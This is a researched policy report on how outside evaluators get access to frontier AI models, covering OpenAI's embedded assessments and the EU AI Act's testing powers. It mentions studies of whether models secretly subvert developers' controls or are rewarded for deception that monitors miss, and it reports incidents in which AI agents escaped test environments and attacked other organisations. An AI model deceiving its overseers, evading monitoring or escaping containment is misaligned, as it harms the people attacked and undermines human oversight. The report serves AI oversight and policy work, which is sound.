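On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. Their tasks mostly concern alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended.

| Organisation | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Only approved employees may discuss confidential matters with it |
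| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good answers | The first assessment covers only that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some |

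Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff approved by OpenAI get six weeks of access from early December. They can read the models' raw reasoning and a large number of transcripts from training and testing. OpenAI pays for computing but not for Transluce's work. OpenAI also decides whether to grant any request for more access, and it can ask Transluce to remove non-public information from the report.

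Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes. These are useful protections, but Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

Critics made the same point about the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for this kind of assessment yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

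In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the pilots and thought well of the evaluators. He accepted that the programme might satisfy the voluntary White House accord OpenAI signed in September, but did not think it met the promise of employee-like access. He noted that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed.

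### The dispute over Apollo's scope

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. They are to examine four claims:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' controls.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

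In early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of this work as "one part of one model's training" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, answered that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give Apollo. According to Infobae, Chen said that evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, transcripts, monitoring systems and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed that Meinke was trying to influence decisions while talks continued.

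The two accounts are partly compatible, because even OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning is only one part of one model's training. They may also cover different periods. OpenAI had announced Apollo's work in two stages, and Chen was talking about initial access, while Meinke meant the full scope. Neither man publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell how much Apollo will eventually see.

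The restriction would matter a great deal if it lasted. Records of a training run may show whether it rewarded subversion, but they can't show what models did later when OpenAI's staff used them. Nightingale predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report an inconclusive result.

Six people would have trouble with the third claim even if OpenAI gave them everything. If each read 50 randomly chosen transcripts a day for 80 working days, together they would read 24,000. If none of those contained an attempt at subversion, the 95 per cent upper limit on the true rate would be about

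$$\frac{3}{24{,}000}=\frac{1}{8{,}000}$$

That would still allow about 125 attempts in a million tasks. The team could do better by concentrating on suspicious cases or using AI to search the rest, but AI makes mistakes of its own. Three outside researchers who investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July spent only six days on site and delegated much of their analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, as Mother Jones reports. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

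Apollo's agreement at least lets it tell readers about these limits by listing the questions it couldn't assess and explaining how redactions affected its conclusions. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish important information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

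### Open and selected access compared

| | Public API | Chosen evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Answers, and sometimes logprobs | Some unreleased models, raw reasoning, training records, internal tests and interviews |
| Number of testers | Anyone who can open an account and pay | A few organisations, with teams of six in the two largest known cases |
| Independence | The company doesn't choose the testers but can suspend them | The company chooses the organisations and may have to approve each person |
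| Freedom to publish | No review beforehand, though the terms of service forbid some tests | Redactions at least, and sometimes approval by the company |
| Watching the live service | Possible for as long as the model is on sale | Mostly short projects on training and internal use |

The difference in independence is partly financial. METR and Transluce accept no payment from the companies for these assessments, and Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they evaluate. But METR accepts free access and tokens, and an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be tactful, as does a researcher who depends on a company's credits. Goodfire's position is the most awkward because OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that thezvi relays, though Goodfire turned the idea down.

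Brundage and colleagues propose several remedies. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and wait for a period before moving between auditing and the industry. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor, and a separate body would supervise the auditors themselves. (EU rules set their own conditions for external evaluators.)

### Whether chosen evaluators could replace open access

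For some questions, thousands of strangers don't need to test a model through an API if six people can read its training records. Those records could show that the company's training rewards deception in cases its monitors don't cover, which no number of API requests would reveal.

However, the chosen evaluators mostly don't monitor deployed models for changes. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. None of the four is designed to detect a faulty server, a new default setting or a recently tightened filter. METR's team at Anthropic might be able to investigate such a fault, but it can't read the customer conversations in which the fault would appear. Limited access to those conversations had already slowed Anthropic's own engineers in 2025.

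The number of testers matters too. Suppose a flaw is so obscure that each outside tester has only a 1 per cent chance of noticing it. If 500 people test independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

$$1-0.99^{500}\approx 99.3\%$$

Six insiders would each need a 56 per cent chance of finding a flaw to do as well together. They may well have that chance if the flaw is recorded in the training data, but are unlikely to if it affects a few requests in a thousand on a single cloud service.

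Open access also lets people correct one another's work. Narayanan and Kapoor could demonstrate the flaw in the GPT-4 study's first primality test because they could query the same snapshots. If OpenAI had given only the original researchers access, critics could have objected to the test's design but not shown how it affected the results. Nobody outside OpenAI will be able to repeat Apollo's or Transluce's work unless OpenAI agrees.

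Transluce itself says that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of public oversight. Brundage and colleagues, who argue for deep access, also want automated monitoring of API behaviour between the deep assessments. Companies could assign this monitoring to approved auditors, but an outsider with an ordinary account has an advantage because the company didn't choose her and may not know she is testing.

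### Whether the strongest models are too dangerous for open access

The case for restricting access is strongest for models that can find and exploit weaknesses in software. A company that sells such a model to everyone also sells it to criminals, and it can't take back an answer that someone has already used in an attack. Filters help, but people find ways around them, and approving customers one at a time reduces the number who can try.

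The release of GPT-6 Astra is evidence against applying this argument to whole models. OpenAI judged that it could sell a model with advanced hacking skills to the public as long as that version refused to use them. If its safeguards work reasonably well, outsiders can test nearly everything else, and only tests of the dangerous skills need to be limited to approved testers. Restricting Mythos 5.1 to partners also prevents other outsiders from studying its medical advice, political answers and stability, even though such studies pose little risk of this kind.

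Blocking people by nationality is even less connected to the risk. The June order would have shut out a British hospital testing Fable 5 on medical questions, but an American criminal would have passed the nationality check. A government may have other reasons for such a rule, like keeping an advantage over rival countries, but these don't show that open testing is dangerous.

A company that doesn't trust its safeguards at all could still let anyone ask its restricted model harmless questions from a published list. Outsiders could use these questions to detect changes in the model and measure its accuracy on ordinary subjects. The company would have to reject every other prompt, even if it limited each response to one token, because an attacker could add each token to the next prompt and build up a long answer.

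A dishonest company could recognise the listed questions and send them to a better model, and outsiders couldn't catch this by adding their own questions. An evaluator with access to the routing software could check whether the listed questions go to the same model as the approved customers' requests.

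## Access rights under the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

An outside evaluator can normally inspect a company's routing software only if the company agrees. In the European Union, the AI Act lets the European Commission, which enforces these rules through its AI Office, demand access to test a company's models and inspect the systems that serve them. The Act gives independent researchers no such right, but signatories to the voluntary Code of Practice promise to give some of them free access and not to punish them for testing.

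### What the Commission can demand

These powers cover general-purpose AI models, which underlie chatbots and agents. Providers of the most advanced models must also address what the Act calls systemic risks. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes these as large-scale harms such as chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026.

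The Commission can begin by requesting information under Article 91 of the Act. The provider must then hand over the documentation that the Act requires it to keep, plus any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. This could include a record of changes to a safety filter if the provider relies on the filter to control a systemic risk.

If the answers aren't enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can test the model itself under Article 92, after consulting a board of member states. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's Scientific Panel, which has 60 independent experts according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Article 92 mentions access through APIs, source code and other technical means. The Commission spelled out those means in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*,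 which it adopted on 20 July. They would remove most of the obstacles that an ordinary API customer faces:

| Obstacle for an API customer | What the Commission can require |
|---|---|
| Rate limits and slow answers | A minimum speed and capacity for the test |
| Safeguards that hide what a model can do | Access without constraints that "materially impede" the evaluation |
| Hidden prompts and withheld logprobs | Any access that employees have, including to the system's internal state |
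| No way to check which weights produced an answer | Access to the weights and to the servers that run the model |
| A company that records the tester's questions | An end to logging of the Commission's access |

With the logs switched off, a company cannot study the Commission's questions afterwards, but it could still recognise them as they arrive. The regulation also allows companies to send the Commission information in near real time through an API, which could in principle give it a running record of changes to prompts and filters.

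The Commission can appoint independent experts to test models. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. This could complicate the appointment of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, whose relevant experience comes partly from working inside these companies. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, but a company could cite them to object to an appointment. Experts must also keep sensitive information confidential, so the public may learn little from an evaluation.

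According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission can fine companies that withhold access to a general-purpose AI model, give misleading information or break the Act's other rules on these models. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. In urgent cases the Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

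### Requests but no known evaluation

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets. One covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

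The letters were headed "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company may ignore a simple request for certain AI systems. Article 91 contains no such exception for general-purpose models, and companies seem to have treated the letters as compulsory. In November the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, said all of them had replied to the safety questions (Diário de Notícias, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*).

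On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, this time about the incidents in which their agents had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information". So there is no public sign that it has used its power to test a model.

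A case about these incidents could also fail because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that specialists think this exemption covers the incidents, but that a Commission official thinks the Act can apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The exemption matters less for drift monitoring, which concerns models already on sale.

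The Commission is not known to have asked for anything that would tell researchers which version of a model they are using. In September its spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that it could restrict or even recall models. But *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission would not say which versions were available in the EU.

### Where a researcher can take her findings

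Outside evidence could be useful to the Commission. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen admitted the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. But a researcher who finds that a provider's safeguards have weakened can't report this through the AI Office's public complaint form. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the form doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model providers.

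Downstream providers, companies that build their own AI systems on someone else's model, can submit complaints about those duties through a separate channel. A hospital software company could submit its monitoring data if it believed that the model's developer had broken the Act. It would need to identify a breach of a specific duty, because a decline in the quality of the model's answers is not necessarily illegal. Whistleblowers can also report anonymously through another channel, but only if they have a professional connection to the provider.

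A researcher without such a connection could publish her results and hope that the Scientific Panel notices them. The panel can then alert the AI Office, which may decide to run its own test, but the researcher has no right to an answer.

### What the Code promises outside evaluators

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it that summer. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign have to show compliance some other way.

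Virkkunen describes outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the Act. This goes further than Article 55, which requires adversarial testing but doesn't specify that outsiders must do it. Signatories to the Code, however, promise to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they search early and still can't find a suitable evaluator.

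Measure 3.5 of the Safety and Security chapter covers the period after release, and is the part closest to the subject of deployed models. Signatories promise an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to three things:

- the released versions that are most capable in ways relevant to the risk
- the reasoning text of those versions, if available
- the corresponding versions with the fewest safeguards, including their reasoning text if available

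The last of these would let an evaluator compare a model's ability with what its safeguards allow, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies can provide the access through an API, on their premises, on hardware they supply or by publishing the weights. They must publish criteria for judging applications, which can differ for each kind of access. They also promise not to train on the test questions or answers without the evaluator's permission.

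Under the same measure, signatories commit not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for their tests or for publishing the findings. Technical retaliation presumably includes closing an account. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure policy, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

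This is more definite than most voluntary safe harbours, particularly those that let the company alone decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. Thirty business days is about six weeks, less than half the 90 days common in computer security, but too long for a short-lived fault.

The protection covers the independent evaluators to whom the measure applies, not everyone with an API key, and it concerns systemic risks. Testing whether Claude helps with cyberattacks fits that scope well, but testing whether it has become worse at medical questions probably doesn't.

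The research credits from OpenAI and Anthropic fall short of Measure 3.5 because they don't include model versions with fewer safeguards or exempt anyone from the usage policies. If either company relied on its credits to comply with the Code, suspending a participant for a safety test would be hard to reconcile with the promise not to retaliate.

### How much access is "appropriate"

The Code leaves a lot to the companies' judgement. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that it calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. Appropriate access can follow best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and they propose a level of access for each:

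| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2, "the state of the art" | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3, "more innovative" | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

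The black-box level can include a model's reasoning text and a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, so it may offer much more than a production API. At the grey-box level, an evaluator might get logprobs, which would allow the cheap monitoring that Chauvin and colleagues developed. White-box access lets an evaluator see the model's internal activations and train it further.

Information matters as much as access to the model. Evaluators who know how a company configured its safeguards can design tests for their likely weaknesses, and if they have seen the company's own results, they can look for what it missed. Evaluators may also have too little time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas longer assessments can exceed 20 working days. An evaluator who discovers a fault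 in a test may not have time to fix it and start again within a week.

The researchers matched these levels to the Code's wording based on their own interpretation, and they expect the standards to change. The Commission could decide that a powerful new model needs more than AL1. Until it does, a company could give a few evaluators black-box access and little information, and argue that this is best practice.

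Companies have reasons to be careful, because evaluators with deeper access could leak trade secrets or help an attacker get around the safeguards, and somebody has to supervise them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can mostly manage these risks with secure interfaces, temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements, which other industries already use. But confidentiality agreements can also restrict what an evaluator publishes, so an arrangement that is safer for the company may leave everyone else with less information.

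Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that even deep access would leave a gap, because companies decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing but don't have to disclose that these are choices. She proposes classifying these choices publicly so that the AI Office can compare companies. For tests of deployed models, the classification could include which snapshot and filters a company tested and how large a change would prompt a retest.

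### Whether a silent change would trigger a report

Signatories of the Code send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk. The report includes the system prompt and describes the safeguards, so the regulator gets information that an API customer can't see. A signatory must update the report if a change seriously undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. If the change is deliberate, the signatory must finish the update before releasing the change. It must also send a new report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

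These rules would cover some silent changes but not others:

| Change | Would the company have to update its report? |
|---|---|
| It deliberately loosens a filter for questions about biological weapons | Probably, and before the change goes live |
| It tightens the same filter | Probably not, because the risk falls |
| It adds an instruction to give shorter answers | Almost certainly not, even if coding gets slightly worse |
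| A fault switches the filter off for some requests | Probably, if the effect is serious, but only after the company notices |

The second and third changes could invalidate a researcher's comparison without increasing any systemic risk. The component trigger that Abraham and Bucknall propose would cover both changes. The first change would trigger a report to the AI Office, but not necessarily a public one. The Code requires companies to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so a researcher monitoring refusals might see a sudden shift and find no announcement.

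The fourth case depends on the company's own monitoring, and Anthropic's took weeks to find its server bugs in 2025. An outside evaluator could help. Suppose a filter normally lets through 2 per cent of dangerous requests, and a fault raises this to 4 per cent. By the sample-size formula used earlier, the evaluator would need to send about 1,140 dangerous requests before the fault and as many after it to detect the change reliably. An ordinary customer who sent that many would risk losing their account, so the promise not to retaliate could make such a test possible.

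The regulator still depends heavily on what companies tell it. In an open letter described by Uuk, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to develop the capacity to check claims such as evaluation results. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has gone further and proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

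### Data access under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, does give outside researchers access rights. If a national regulator approves their project, they can request internal data from very large platforms and search engines to study risks such as illegal content and harm to elections or public health. This data might show what voters asked AI models and were told, which API tests can't show. The 2024 election study, for example, recorded models' answers to the researchers' own questions.

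The right covers only services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has formally designated. In 2025 OpenAI reported about 120 million such users for ChatGPT's search function, and the Commission began to consider designating it. The data-access duties begin only after a formal decision, and a designation of the search function might leave out other parts of ChatGPT and OpenAI's API.

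Researchers can more easily get data about a chatbot that is built into a designated platform. X is one such platform, and Help Net Security reports that the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act in January 2026 over X's Grok tool. An approved researcher could therefore ask X for data about Grok's replies there. The request would not cover use of Grok through xAI's separate API or entitle the researcher to run her own tests on either service.

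### Audits in Illinois

In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 takes a different approach by requiring audits of AI developers. The auditor gets access, but researchers in general still have to use the public API on the company's terms.
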